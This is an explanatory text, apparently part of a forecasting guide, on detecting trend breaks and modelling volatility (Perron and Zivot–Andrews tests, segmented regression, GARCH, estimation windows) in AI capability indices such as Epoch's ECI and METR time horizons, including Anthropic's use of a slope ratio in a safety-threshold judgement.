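
A break also distorts unit-root tests. Perron showed in 1989 that a series that varies around a bent trend line tends to look like a random walk when the forecaster fits a straight one. The deviations from the straight line stay positive or negative for years at a time, and a test that doesn't allow for the bend treats them as shocks that don't fade. When Perron allowed for a break at the 1929 crash, he rejected a unit root for most of a well-known set of US economic series.

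Eric Zivot and Andrews objected in 1992 that Perron had picked 1929 because he knew what happened then, an objection that also applies to Chow's test. They instead searched for the break date that made the evidence against a unit root strongest, and used a stricter cut-off to allow for the search. For a change of slope, the cut-off is about −4.4, compared with −3.4 for the ordinary test in a long series. With this cut-off, they could no longer reject a unit root for several of Perron's series.

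For the 14 quarter-end values of the record ECI, the straight-line version of the test estimated φ at 0.62, with a statistic of −2.6. Allowing the slope to change at the best date, December 2023, lowered the estimate to 0.31, as expected from Perron's argument, but the statistic was still only −3.0. The change of slope accounts for much of the persistence, but 13 quarterly changes and four estimated coefficients leave too little information to rule out a random walk.

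A forecaster can't decide separately whether the trend broke and whether the series follows a random walk or varies around a trend line. Accumulated shocks in a random walk can explain part of an apparent bend, so a forecaster who assumes a trend line instead will find breaks more easily.

### Segmented regression and the 2024 speed-up

Most published work on AI progress takes the trend-line side. It fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint τ:

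y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + e(t)

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it. The forecaster tries many values of τ, keeps the one with the smallest squared error, and then compares the bent line with a straight one by the Bayesian information criterion, BIC = −2·log L + k·log n. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With n = 17 points, each extra parameter adds 2.8 to the BIC, and the bent line has two extra parameters, the second slope and τ.

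Epoch AI used this method to date the speed-up to April 2024. To get more data from before the suspected break, it extended the index back to December 2021 by relaxing its usual requirements for benchmark coverage. This gave 149 AI models, 17 of which set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 breakpoints, excluding the first and last tenth of the dates, and the best was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90% increase in its headline.

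| | Straight line | Two segments |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

Epoch uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC) without the small-sample correction, and converts the break model's advantage of 5.2 into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the break. With the correction, the advantage falls to about 1.6 and the ratio to roughly 2. Both versions also penalize the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which is too small a penalty for a search over 5,000 dates.

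Epoch's analysts also resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break. Resampling treats the points as independent, so these intervals are too narrow if deviations from the trend persist from one point to the next.

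Starting in 2021 gives a more believable early slope than the 1.6 points a year in the worked example, because the longer period includes the climb to GPT-4. But the early scores are poorly estimated, and four of the six records before the breakpoint come from before 2023. The first is DeepMind's Gopher, which scores 104 with an interval from 82 to 110. Google's GLaM set the next record, 109, five days later. Modeled as a random walk, the extended series drifts upward by 9.9 points a year before April 2024 if it starts at Gopher, and by 7.9 if it starts at GLaM.

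After the break, the drift in that series is 16.6, which differs from the Gopher figure by 6.7. With the volatility of 4.8 from the earlier example, that difference has a standard error of 4.9, so it is about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The same records that look like good evidence of a bend in a trend line are therefore weak evidence of a change in the drift of a random walk. Epoch's conclusion hardly changed when its analysts left out the models from before 2023, but the series then starts with the long wait after GPT-4 again.

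The cause of the break is at least as uncertain as its date. Epoch says the speed-up roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, but o1-preview came out five months after the estimated break and about three weeks after the end of its 90% interval. The method may explain part of the mismatch. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't represent a sudden jump. If the record jumped in late 2024, the second line would have to start climbing earlier to pass through the higher scores.

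METR's time horizons offer a partial check. Epoch finds that they began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, which would cut a doubling time of seven months to five. Ho and colleagues cite a larger speed-up of 75% in the same measure, from a doubling time of seven months to four. Both measures point to a change in 2024, but the dates differ by six months. Epoch's original analysis compared the bent line only with a straight one, not with a smooth curve. Epoch returned to this gap in April 2026 by comparing eight curves.

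### False alarms

A forecaster can measure how often a break test is wrong by running it on simulated data where the right answer is known. Ho and colleagues simulated AI models whose capability rose linearly, with random noise, and in some runs began to rise faster at a set date. A typical run had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model evaluated on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They estimated the models' capability scores from the benchmark results, fitted two joined lines to the frontier models' scores, and declared an acceleration if the second slope was at least twice the first.

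With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect.

In runs with no acceleration, the test falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, a detection can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6, which is enough to raise a 20% probability to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a detection as a reason to look further, and they call their own detection method fairly ad hoc.

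The high rate is unsurprising because the rule only checks whether the ratio of two estimated slopes reaches 2. It ignores how uncertain the slopes are, so a short, noisy second segment can easily cross the threshold. On the real data, the same procedure found a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 and 0.689 capability units a year. Their ratio is 1.95, so the best-known break in AI progress narrowly failed the test. Both analyses use nearly the same scores, so this result doesn't independently confirm Epoch's.

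Detection within three months also depends on the noise being independent around a line. In a random walk, accumulated shocks can imitate a faster drift for much longer. Take a volatility of 3.6 points per root year, which is what remains in the ECI records after allowing for the April 2024 break, and suppose the drift changes with two years of data before the change and one year after. The difference between the two drifts then has a standard error of

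3.6 × √(1/2 + 1/1) ≈ 4.4 points a year

The estimated difference in drift has to be about 2.9 standard errors, or 13 points a year, to reach Andrews's cut-off of 8.7. After a full year, the test would therefore have only about an even chance of detecting a rise from 16 to 29 points a year.

Repeated testing adds more false alarms. If a laboratory ran a 5% test every quarter for three years and the twelve tests were independent, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive tests share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Sequential tests use cut-offs that allow for repeated looks, and Ho and colleagues suggest them as an improvement.

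### A slowdown instead of a speed-up

The same few points can also support the opposite story. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025:

h = γ · σ(δ₁·d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, σ is the logistic function and γ is a ceiling that the horizon h never passes. Growth on this curve looks exponential at first, is fastest at the inflection point, and then slows. Kwa and colleagues had also considered such a curve but placed the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, which is before the end of their data.

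Ge and colleagues' curve fits the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a typical error of about 5 minutes instead of 18. But they fitted it by minimizing squared errors in minutes, whereas METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. When errors are measured in minutes and squared, a 10% error on GPT-5.1 Codex Max counts about nine times as much as a 100% error on GPT-4. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the comparison uses a measure that METR's curve wasn't fitted to minimize. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and the larger problem that they tested the curve on the same points they had used to fit it. They present it as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and don't claim that it gives a reliable forecast.

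The 2026 measurements refute the simple logistic curve, which reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. In Epoch AI's published version of METR's data, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 110 minutes in July, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of around three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit and had a time horizon of 4.8 hours on the same original tasks. Its interval runs from 1.8 to 20 hours, so that result alone wouldn't have been decisive. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. The switch to METR's revised suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, which is too little to explain a figure more than four times the ceiling.

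Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, whose forecast has been less inaccurate. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for what reasoning adds. The first curve's inflection point is in November 2024 and the second's is in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both the forecast and METR's exponential were too low for the spring of 2026, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives only about five hours by April. It is harder to judge whether horizons flattened afterwards, because METR considered its June figures unreliable and then changed its tasks. METR's November update found that gains were continuing on tasks with verifiable answers.

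The reasoning behind this second model is more likely to hold up than the dates it gives. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of staggered S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last curve passes its inflection point. A long exponential record is therefore consistent both with growth that will continue and with growth that depends on separate breakthroughs that might stop, and no test on past scores can tell the two apart.

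### A slope ratio in a safety decision

Anthropic now uses a break estimate when it decides how dangerous a new model is. It introduced the measure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on capabilities and risks that it published with the model in April 2026. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI systems that could dramatically speed up AI research, and one sign of crossing it would be a doubling in the pace of progress attributable to AI.

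Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI from about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It keeps only the models that advanced its own frontier, splits the trend at a chosen model, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. It does this with each of the three preceding models as the breakpoint. The card gives a range of 1.86 to 4.3 for the ratio, and an unofficial summary, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, lists the slopes:

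| Breakpoint | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after (points a year) | Ratio | Later frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 1 |

The highest ratio comes from a segment with one new model, and Claude Mythos Preview is the last point in all three segments. Its score is uncertain because most benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic refitted the index with groups of benchmarks and models removed, and repeated the analysis at each past release date to see whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. The direction of the bend stayed the same, but its size varied widely.

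Restricting the fit to frontier models also discards evidence. According to a statement from Anthropic, quoted in the discussion of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, and the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 above it. Opus 4.7 didn't beat the record, so it had no effect on the slope ratio, but one would expect a model near the old line after a one-off jump. This evidence is weak because a company can release a smaller model while its best one stays on the faster trend.

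A ratio around 2 could have been enough to cross the threshold, but Anthropic decided, for mostly non-statistical reasons, that the model didn't cross it. It interviewed the human researchers whose advances it credited for the gains, and said that the AI models available at the time had given no significant help. It also noted that a bend in the trend up to this model reflects the tools used to build it, not what the model itself will contribute. Staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that gain, because research also needs compute. Early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own proved overstated when examined.

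The first of these reasons is the most important and the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the advances confidential, though it gave external reviewers more information. Anthropic also said it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Later scores make a one-off jump less likely. In September 2026, the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* described Anthropic's newest score as right on the trend that began with Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card for those models, Anthropic again judged that the threshold had not been crossed, because it did not observe a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, with an interval that includes 2, which makes that judgement harder to defend on pace alone. Much of the judgement now depends on how much of the speed-up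 AI caused, which a break test cannot measure.

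## Modelling changing volatility with GARCH

The size of the surprises in a series can change over time, just as the drift can. In September 2024, o1-mini raised the record ECI by 6.6 points, and three months later o1 raised it by 6.2. No other increment in the worked example exceeds 3.4. If large surprises tend to cluster, a forecaster should widen the forecast range after one and narrow it again when progress becomes steadier. A random walk with constant volatility doesn't allow for this.

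Economists use ARCH and GARCH models to forecast changing volatility. These models need hundreds of observations, and the ECI example has 16 increments.

### From ARCH to GARCH

Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, proposed a model in which the variance of the next innovation depends on the square of the last one:

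σ²(t) = ω + α·e(t−1)²

Econometricians had usually treated heteroscedasticity, or changing variance, as a defect to correct. ARCH models instead predict how the variance changes, as Engle (2001) later explained. In the UK data, the estimated variance of inflation rose substantially in the 1970s.

In this simple version, the effect of a shock fades quickly unless α is large. A slower decline requires more past squares, each with its own coefficient. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, replaced the long list of squares with the previous variance. The most common version is GARCH(1,1), with one past square and one past variance:

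σ²(t) = ω + α·e(t−1)² + β·σ²(t−1)

A variance can't be negative, and the conditions ω > 0, α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0 guarantee that it never will be. The series is stationary if α + β is below 1. The average squared innovation then equals the average variance, V, so V = ω + (α + β)V, which gives the long-run variance:

V = ω / (1 − α − β)

After a shock, the expected gap between the variance and V shrinks to α + β times its previous size at each step. The half-life, the number of steps until the gap halves, is therefore log(0.5) / log(α + β).

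With ω = 0.4, α = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the long-run variance is 0.4/0.1 = 4, a standard deviation of 2 points, and the half-life is 6.6 steps. In the table, the variance starts at its long-run value, and a surprise of 6 points is followed by smaller ones.

| Step | Innovation | Variance | Standard deviation | Variance expected after the 6-point surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | |
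| 1 | 1.0 | 10.4 | 3.2 | 10.4 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| 5 | | 4.2 | 2.1 | 8.2 |

At step 1 the variance is 0.4 + 0.2 × 36 + 0.7 × 4 = 10.4. It then falls faster than expected because the next four innovations are small. With innovations of typical size, it would still be 8.2 at step 5.

Changing variance also produces more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same overall variance. *Modeling Daily Returns with the GARCH Model* (Zivot, 2016) gives the example of an ARCH model with α = 0.5. Its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 9, compared with 3 for the normal distribution, even though each innovation is normal given the past.

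### Estimating and testing the model

Nobody observes σ²(t) directly, so the forecaster can't fit the variance equation by ordinary regression. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. For normal innovations, the logarithm of the likelihood is

log L = −½ · Σ [ log 2π + log σ²(t) + e(t)²/σ²(t) ]

The forecaster picks trial values for the parameters and a starting variance, calculates σ²(1), σ²(2) and so on, and adds up the terms of log L. A computer repeats this with new trial values until log L stops rising. The term log σ²(t) penalizes a needlessly wide range, and e(t)²/σ²(t) penalizes a surprise that is large for the range. The starting variance hardly matters in a long series, but with β = 0.9 it still has a weight of 19% after 16 steps.

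Before fitting a GARCH model, the forecaster can check for changing variance with the ARCH-LM (Lagrange multiplier) test, which Engle introduced along with the ARCH model. The forecaster fits the drift, squares the residuals, and regresses each squared residual on the one before. The test statistic is the number of pairs times the regression's R². In a long series with constant variance, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

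If the forecaster ignores the uneven gaps between records, the statistic for the 16 ECI increments is 2.0, mainly because of the consecutive jumps to o1-mini and o1. But those jumps followed gaps of 84 and 96 days, which are longer than most. If the forecaster adjusts each expected increment for the length of its gap and divides each surprise by the square root of that length, the statistic falls to 0.2. Leaving out the year-long gap after GPT-4 lowers it to 0.04.

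These results don't show that the variance is constant. With 15 pairs, the correlation between neighbouring squared surprises must be about 0.5 to reach the cut-off. An ARCH model fitted to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index implies a correlation of a little over 0.2, and the test would usually miss an effect of that size in the ECI.

### How many observations the model needs

Hwang and Valls Pereira (2004) tested how much data it takes to estimate these models by simulating series with known parameters and trying to recover those parameters. In *Small Sample Properties of GARCH Estimates and Persistence*, they recommend at least 250 observations for ARCH(1) and 500 for GARCH(1,1).

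In Hwang and Valls Pereira's simulations with 100 observations and true values of α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, the standard GARCH fit produced a solution that satisfied the positivity conditions only 17% of the time. When they relaxed those conditions, most fits succeeded, but the average estimate of β was −0.62.

Requiring α to be non-negative can also make volatility appear to change when it is constant. In simulations of 100 observations with constant variance, the average estimate of α in the ARCH model was 0.09, although the true value was 0. Without this requirement, random error should make about half of the estimates negative. Ruling out negative estimates makes the average too high.

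Real data gave similar results. The estimate of β from 2,000 daily returns on the S&P 500 was 0.91. When Hwang and Valls Pereira split the same returns into blocks of 100 and relaxed the conditions, the average estimate was 0.01.

At about five records a year, collecting 250 ECI increments would take nearly 50 years, and collecting 500 would take nearly a century. These minimums are only rules of thumb. Hwang and Valls Pereira say that 100 observations may be enough when α is large, and that 1,000 may be too few when α is small.

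The original applications also used less data than recommended. According to *The story of GARCH* (Bollerslev, 2023), Engle's inflation series ran from 1958 to 1977, about 80 quarters, and Bollerslev's own covered 36 years of US inflation, about 144 quarters. Engle also had fewer parameters to estimate because he fixed the relative weights of the past squared errors in advance, making them decline linearly. But even 80 observations are five times as many as the ECI has.

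### What a daily series would produce

Carrying each record forward day by day does not solve the problem. The ECI example then has 1,136 daily changes, more than twice the recommended minimum, but 1,120 of them are zero.

The daily changes have a standard deviation of 0.33 points, so o1-mini's jump is almost 20 standard deviations from the mean. Their kurtosis is about 256. No GARCH model with normal innovations and plausible parameters produces a series like this, with weeks of no change and then a large jump in one day.

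GARCH's main assumption, that a large change makes another more likely soon afterwards, is also wrong here, since the record never moved on two consecutive days. With Hwang and Valls Pereira's estimates for the S&P 500 (α = 0.079 and β = 0.914), the standard deviation would rise to at least 1.8 points on the day after o1-mini's release, giving a 95% range of about ±3.6 points for that day. But the record did not change for the next 95 days.

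If the parameters were estimated freely, a small α could avoid this. The estimated β might still be high, because a high β would let the variance drift down during the 351 zeros after GPT-4 and stay higher once records became frequent. That estimate would only describe the release calendar, though it would look like evidence of persistent volatility. Interpolating between records would be worse, because each invented increment would equal the one before it, creating perfect volatility clusters.

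### Breaks that look like persistent volatility

More data wouldn't help if the series contained breaks that the model didn't allow for. In financial data, estimates of α + β are often very close to 1, which implies that shocks to volatility last a very long time. In *Persistence in variance, structural change, and the GARCH model*, Lamoureux and Lastrapes used daily share returns and simulations to show that ignoring shifts in the variance can exaggerate this persistence. Mikosch and Stărică found that one GARCH(1,1) model described the first ten years of a long series of returns quite well but couldn't describe longer stretches. The biggest break they detected was between 1973 and 1975, around the oil crisis.

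*Neglecting Parameter Changes in Autoregressive Models* (Hillebrand, 2004) gives a geometric explanation. Suppose the variance stays near 1 for several years, then near 9 for several more. If each period's variance is plotted against the previous period's, the points form one cluster around (1, 1) and another around (9, 9). There may be hardly any slope within each cluster, but a single line fitted to all the points has to pass through both, so its slope, which is α + β in a GARCH model, is close to 1.

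Hillebrand's numerical example uses the level of a series instead of its variance, but the geometry is the same. The persistence was about 0.30 within each of three 3,000-point segments, but the estimate rose to 0.98 when Hillebrand fitted one model to all 9,000 points. At five records a year, a shock would take almost seven years to fade by half if the persistence were 0.98, and less than the time to the next record if it were 0.30. The GARCH proof assumes that the variances are observable, which they aren't, though Hillebrand cites simulations in which the effect also appears with estimated variances.

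*Structural Change and long memory in the GARCH(1,1)-model* (Krämer and Tameze Azamo, 2006) reports that a break in the mean can also push the estimated α + β towards 1, even if the variance never changes. Krämer and Tameze Azamo simulated series with a true α + β of 0.6 and a shift in the mean halfway through. As the shift grew, the estimated sum rapidly approached 1. They also compared published estimates from daily financial data, which ranged from 0.73 in a sample of 358 days up to 0.99 in samples of 1,245. They attribute the rise to calendar time rather than the number of observations, since a longer period is more likely to contain a break.

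A forecaster could easily confuse a change in the ECI's drift with a change in its volatility. With one drift for the whole period, volatility falls from 5.6 points per root year in the first eight increments to 3.4 in the last eight. If the model lets the drift change in April 2024, the best date in the earlier break test, volatility is 3.4 in both halves. The apparent fall in volatility could therefore be a change in drift. The apparent change in drift could also be a change in volatility, because the evidence for that break depends on the year after GPT-4.

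In a series this short, we can't predict whether a GARCH model will overestimate or underestimate the persistence of volatility, because ignored breaks push the estimate up while small samples often push it down.

### Measurement error that looks like volatility

Recent ECI scores are more precise than most of the early ones. In the edition with data to December 2025, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is 18 points wide. The interval for o1 runs from 139.9 to 143.8, only 4 points. An increment contains the errors of two scores, so if those errors are independent,

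variance of measured increment = variance of true increment + error variance of old score + error variance of new score

Suppose the true increments always have a standard deviation of 2 points and Epoch's intervals are 90% intervals of a normal distribution. Measurement error in the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus would then raise the standard deviation of the measured increment between them to 7.0 points, compared with only 2.8 for the increment from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A GARCH model would treat this as a large fall in volatility, although the true increments varied as much as before.

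The same edition gives Gemini 3 Pro, its newest record-holder, an interval almost 7 points wide. A forecaster who ignored measurement error could therefore conclude that volatility fell in 2024 and rose again in late 2025.

This calculation probably exaggerates the problem for the ECI, because the errors aren't independent. If they were, Epoch's intervals for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o would imply a typical difference of about 5.5 points from measurement error alone, but the two scores differ by only 1.1. Much of the uncertainty is probably about where the whole group of early models lies on the scale, and that part cancels when the forecaster subtracts one score from another.

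Measurement error with constant variance can also mislead the ARCH-LM test. If a score is 2 points too high, the increment before it is 2 points too large and the one after it is 2 points too small. When independent errors dominate the series, neighbouring increments have a correlation of −0.5, which gives their squares a correlation of 0.25. In a long series, the test would detect the correlation between squares, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that volatility comes in clusters.

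### Where the data are dense

GARCH is far more useful for share prices. A share has about 250 daily returns a year, so two years of data meet the minimum for GARCH(1,1). Bollerslev says this simple model is surprisingly hard to beat in forecasts of new data, although he calls it "obviously not the true model". A forecaster could fit it to Nvidia's share price, or to a daily price for renting AI chips if a reliable series exists.

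Even there, GARCH has competitors. Analysts who have prices from throughout the day can add up the squared intraday returns to get realized volatility, a more accurate measure. *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2026) compared forecasts of realized volatility for the S&P 500 and 40 US shares. A model that switches between hidden states did best one day ahead, and one with long memory generally did best a month ahead. Machine learning methods didn't systematically beat these two. The comparison didn't include GARCH itself. The success of the switching model fits the evidence that volatility has distinct regimes.

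Realized volatility isn't available for benchmarks. A share trades all day, so sampling its price more often provides new information, but the record ECI doesn't change between releases.

The volatility of an AI company's share price is also a poor measure of AI capability. It reflects uncertainty about profits, interest rates and export rules, all of which can change while AI models stay the same. Rapid progress that investors already expect may barely move the price. Low volatility is at most weak evidence that investors don't expect a surprise.

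Chip prices have a more direct connection, because they affect how much compute a laboratory can afford. If its budget is fixed and the chip price has a volatility of 25% a year, a one-standard-deviation price change over a year changes the base-10 log of compute by about 0.11. At the illustrative 8 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that moves the score by about 0.9 points.

A perfect volatility model for chip prices would hardly change the ECI forecast. The random walk's forecast error for the ECI one year ahead has a standard deviation of 5.5 points. Adding chip-price uncertainty raises it to 5.6, and doubling the price volatility raises it only to 5.8.

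Volatility shocks also fade quickly relative to the length of these forecasts. With the S&P 500 estimates above, a shock has a half-life of 99 trading days, so only 17% of it remains after a year and 3% after two. For a forecast of 2028, a GARCH model would give almost the same daily variance at the end of the period as a constant-variance model.

### Simpler models for short series

A forecaster with 16 increments can estimate a drift and a volatility but must take everything else from outside the series. Several simpler models do most of what GARCH was meant to do. The random walk in the worked example already makes the variance proportional to elapsed time, σ²Δ, which removes most of the apparent volatility clustering in the ECI.

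To allow for occasional extreme surprises, the forecaster can replace the normal innovations with Student-t ones. The earlier ranges used the t distribution because the volatility had to be estimated, whereas here the innovations themselves have heavy tails. With five degrees of freedom, a surprise of more than three standard deviations has a probability of 1.2%, compared with 0.3% under a normal distribution. The forecaster has to assume the number of degrees of freedom, because the ECI example has too little data to estimate it reliably. No surprise in that example exceeds 2.1 standard deviations, but even if the t distribution were right, 16 increments would include one above three only about 17% of the time.

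A jump term suits the idea that progress is mostly gradual but sometimes leaps ahead after a discovery:

increment = μΔ + ordinary innovation + jumps

Jumps arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year. If they occur once every three years on average and add an average of 5 points each, they contribute 1.7 points a year to the ECI's total drift of 11.4, leaving 9.7 for ordinary progress. The chance of at least one jump in any given year is 28%. The forecast is lopsided, with most years somewhat below the average and a few far above it. Student-t innovations can't produce this shape because they make good and bad surprises of the same size equally likely.

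The rate of jumps, λ, is very hard to estimate. If a forecaster counts the arrival of reasoning models as the only jump in 3.1 years, the 95% interval for λ runs from one jump in about 120 years to almost two a year. The forecaster could narrow this interval with evidence from other technologies, or show the forecast for several rates.

To allow for measurement error, the forecaster can use a state-space model, which separates the true score from the measured one:

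measured score(t) = true score(t) + measurement error(t)

true score(t) = true score(t−1) + μΔ + e(t)

The variance of e(t) is σ²Δ, as before. The variance of the measurement error comes from Epoch's intervals and can differ for every AI model, so μ and σ are still the only parameters to estimate, apart from the starting level. After each release, the forecaster moves the estimate of the true score part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction is

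P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the measurement error.

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 2 points, so P is 4, and a new AI model scores 3 points above it. If the score is as precise as o1's, R is about 1.4 and the estimate rises by 2.2 points. If the score is as imprecise as GPT-4's, R is about 30 and the estimate rises by less than half a point. A GARCH model would widen the next range in the same way in both cases.

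The separate intervals aren't quite enough for this, because the forecaster also needs to know how the errors of different AI models vary together. A Bayesian estimate of the index can provide that if Epoch publishes the joint results. It is also better to include all the leading AI models than only the record-holders, because the record-holders' measurement errors tend to be positive.

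## Forecasting when the trend has changed or may change again

If progress changed pace in 2024, a forecaster has to decide how much of the earlier data to keep. The span of data used to fit the model is called the estimation window, and its length can matter more than the choice of equation. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling time of the 50% time horizon over three windows. The table extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 5.3 hours in the same release.

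| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 7-fold | 37 hours | 260 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours | 1,600 hours |

After two years, the longest window gives a horizon of less than two weeks of full-time work, and the shortest gives nearly ten months.

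A short window picks up a change of pace sooner, but it contains less data. On METR's original task suite, moving the window's start from 2019 to 2023 increased the width of the interval for the doubling time from 61 to 82 days, even though the doubling time itself fell. METR gives no interval for the window that starts in 2024.

That window also depends most on the newest AI models, whose horizons are the least certain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, partly because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Some recent models are missing altogether, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, listed among the models without a measurement.

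Estimates from the two longer windows have at least been stable. Poleg, who charts METR's results in the online tracker *Old/New*, gives doubling times of about 188 days for all the data and 129 days since 2023, including AI models up to April 2026.

### What data from before the break can add

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that keeping some data from before a break can make forecasts more accurate. The older data bias the estimate towards the old trend, but they also reduce its random error, and this reduction can outweigh the bias.

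The trade-off is easy to work out for a random walk with drift. Suppose the break happened T₂ years ago and changed the drift by δ points a year, and a share w of the window comes from before the break. The volatility σ is the same throughout. Then

expected squared error of the drift = (w·δ)² + (1 − w)·σ²/T₂

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. When w is close to zero, adding a little old data lowers the variance right away but hardly increases the squared bias, which depends on w². The error is smallest at

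w = σ² / (2·δ²·T₂)

The forecaster should use more data from before the break when the break is small, the series is noisy or the break is recent. Pesaran and Timmermann prove similar results for regressions with strictly exogenous explanatory variables. They also find that this older data is more useful if the innovations became more variable at the break, because the older observations are then more precise.

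For the ECI, we assume a trend break on 9 April 2024 and a volatility of 3.8 points per root year. The series has 2.04 years of data after the break but only 13 months before it.

| True change in drift | Best amount of pre-break data | Reduction in the drift's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | all 13 months | 19% |
| 7 points a year | 2 months | 4% |
| 15 points a year | 12 days | 1% |

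Epoch AI's estimates of the pace before and after April 2024 differ by about 7 points a year, and the estimates from the 17 records in the worked example differ by about 15 points a year. If the pace changed by either amount, the old data add almost nothing to the forecast. Using all 13 months of old data would be better than discarding them only if the true change was below about 4.5 points a year.

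But the forecaster has to estimate δ from the same few records. Pesaran and Timmermann tested the effect of this on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. Calculating the best window from the estimated date and size of the break generally gave slightly worse forecasts than discarding the data from before the break, because errors in both estimates affected the choice of window. No method was best in every simulation. Methods that first dated the break did well when it was large, while averaging over many windows did better when it was small. If only the variance changed, using the full series was generally best.

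Misdating the break did little harm to the forecasts in some cases. When a large break came at observation 75 of 100, the dating method placed it at about 62 on average, so the window meant to contain only post-break data included about 13 pre-break observations. The forecasts were still fairly good, as the theory predicts for a recent break.

Both the size and the direction of a break affect an autoregression's forecasts, according to *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*. One likely reason is that short series give estimates of the autoregressive coefficient φ that are too low. Data from before the break raise the estimate and partly cancel this bias if φ was higher then, but make the bias worse if φ was lower.

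### The ECI forecast for April 2027

The worked example forecasts one year ahead from GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3 in April 2026 in Epoch AI's study of GPT-4's lead. It uses no later releases, so they can be used to check the forecast.

| Window | Drift (points a year) | Volatility (points per root year) | Forecast for April 2027 | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 onwards | 11.4 | 4.8 | 172.7 | 5.5 | 161.0 to 184.4 |
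| April 2024 onwards | 16.5 | 3.8 | 177.8 | 4.6 | 167.9 to 187.7 |

The forecasts are 5 points apart, but each lies well inside the other's range, so the result in April 2027 may not show which window was better.

The shorter window makes the drift more uncertain, but it still gives the narrower range because it leaves out the year after GPT-4. A single-drift model has to treat that year as a very large shortfall. The standard deviation of 4.6 is probably too small, because it is calculated as if the break were certain and its date known. The evidence for the break doesn't justify that certainty, since it depends on the same year.

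A forecaster who isn't sure can combine the two. With a 70% weight on the break, which is a judgement and not an estimate, the central forecast is

0.7 × 177.8 + 0.3 × 172.7 = 176.3

The combined variance is the weighted average of the two variances plus 0.7 × 0.3 × 5.1², which accounts for the difference between the forecasts. The standard deviation is 5.4.

The forecast depends more on the window used to estimate the drift than on the edition of the scores. In Epoch AI's September scores, the drift since April 2024 is 16.1 points a year, and Claude Fable 5 set the latest record, 162.5, in June 2026. Extending the drift from that record gives a forecast of 176.5 for April 2027.

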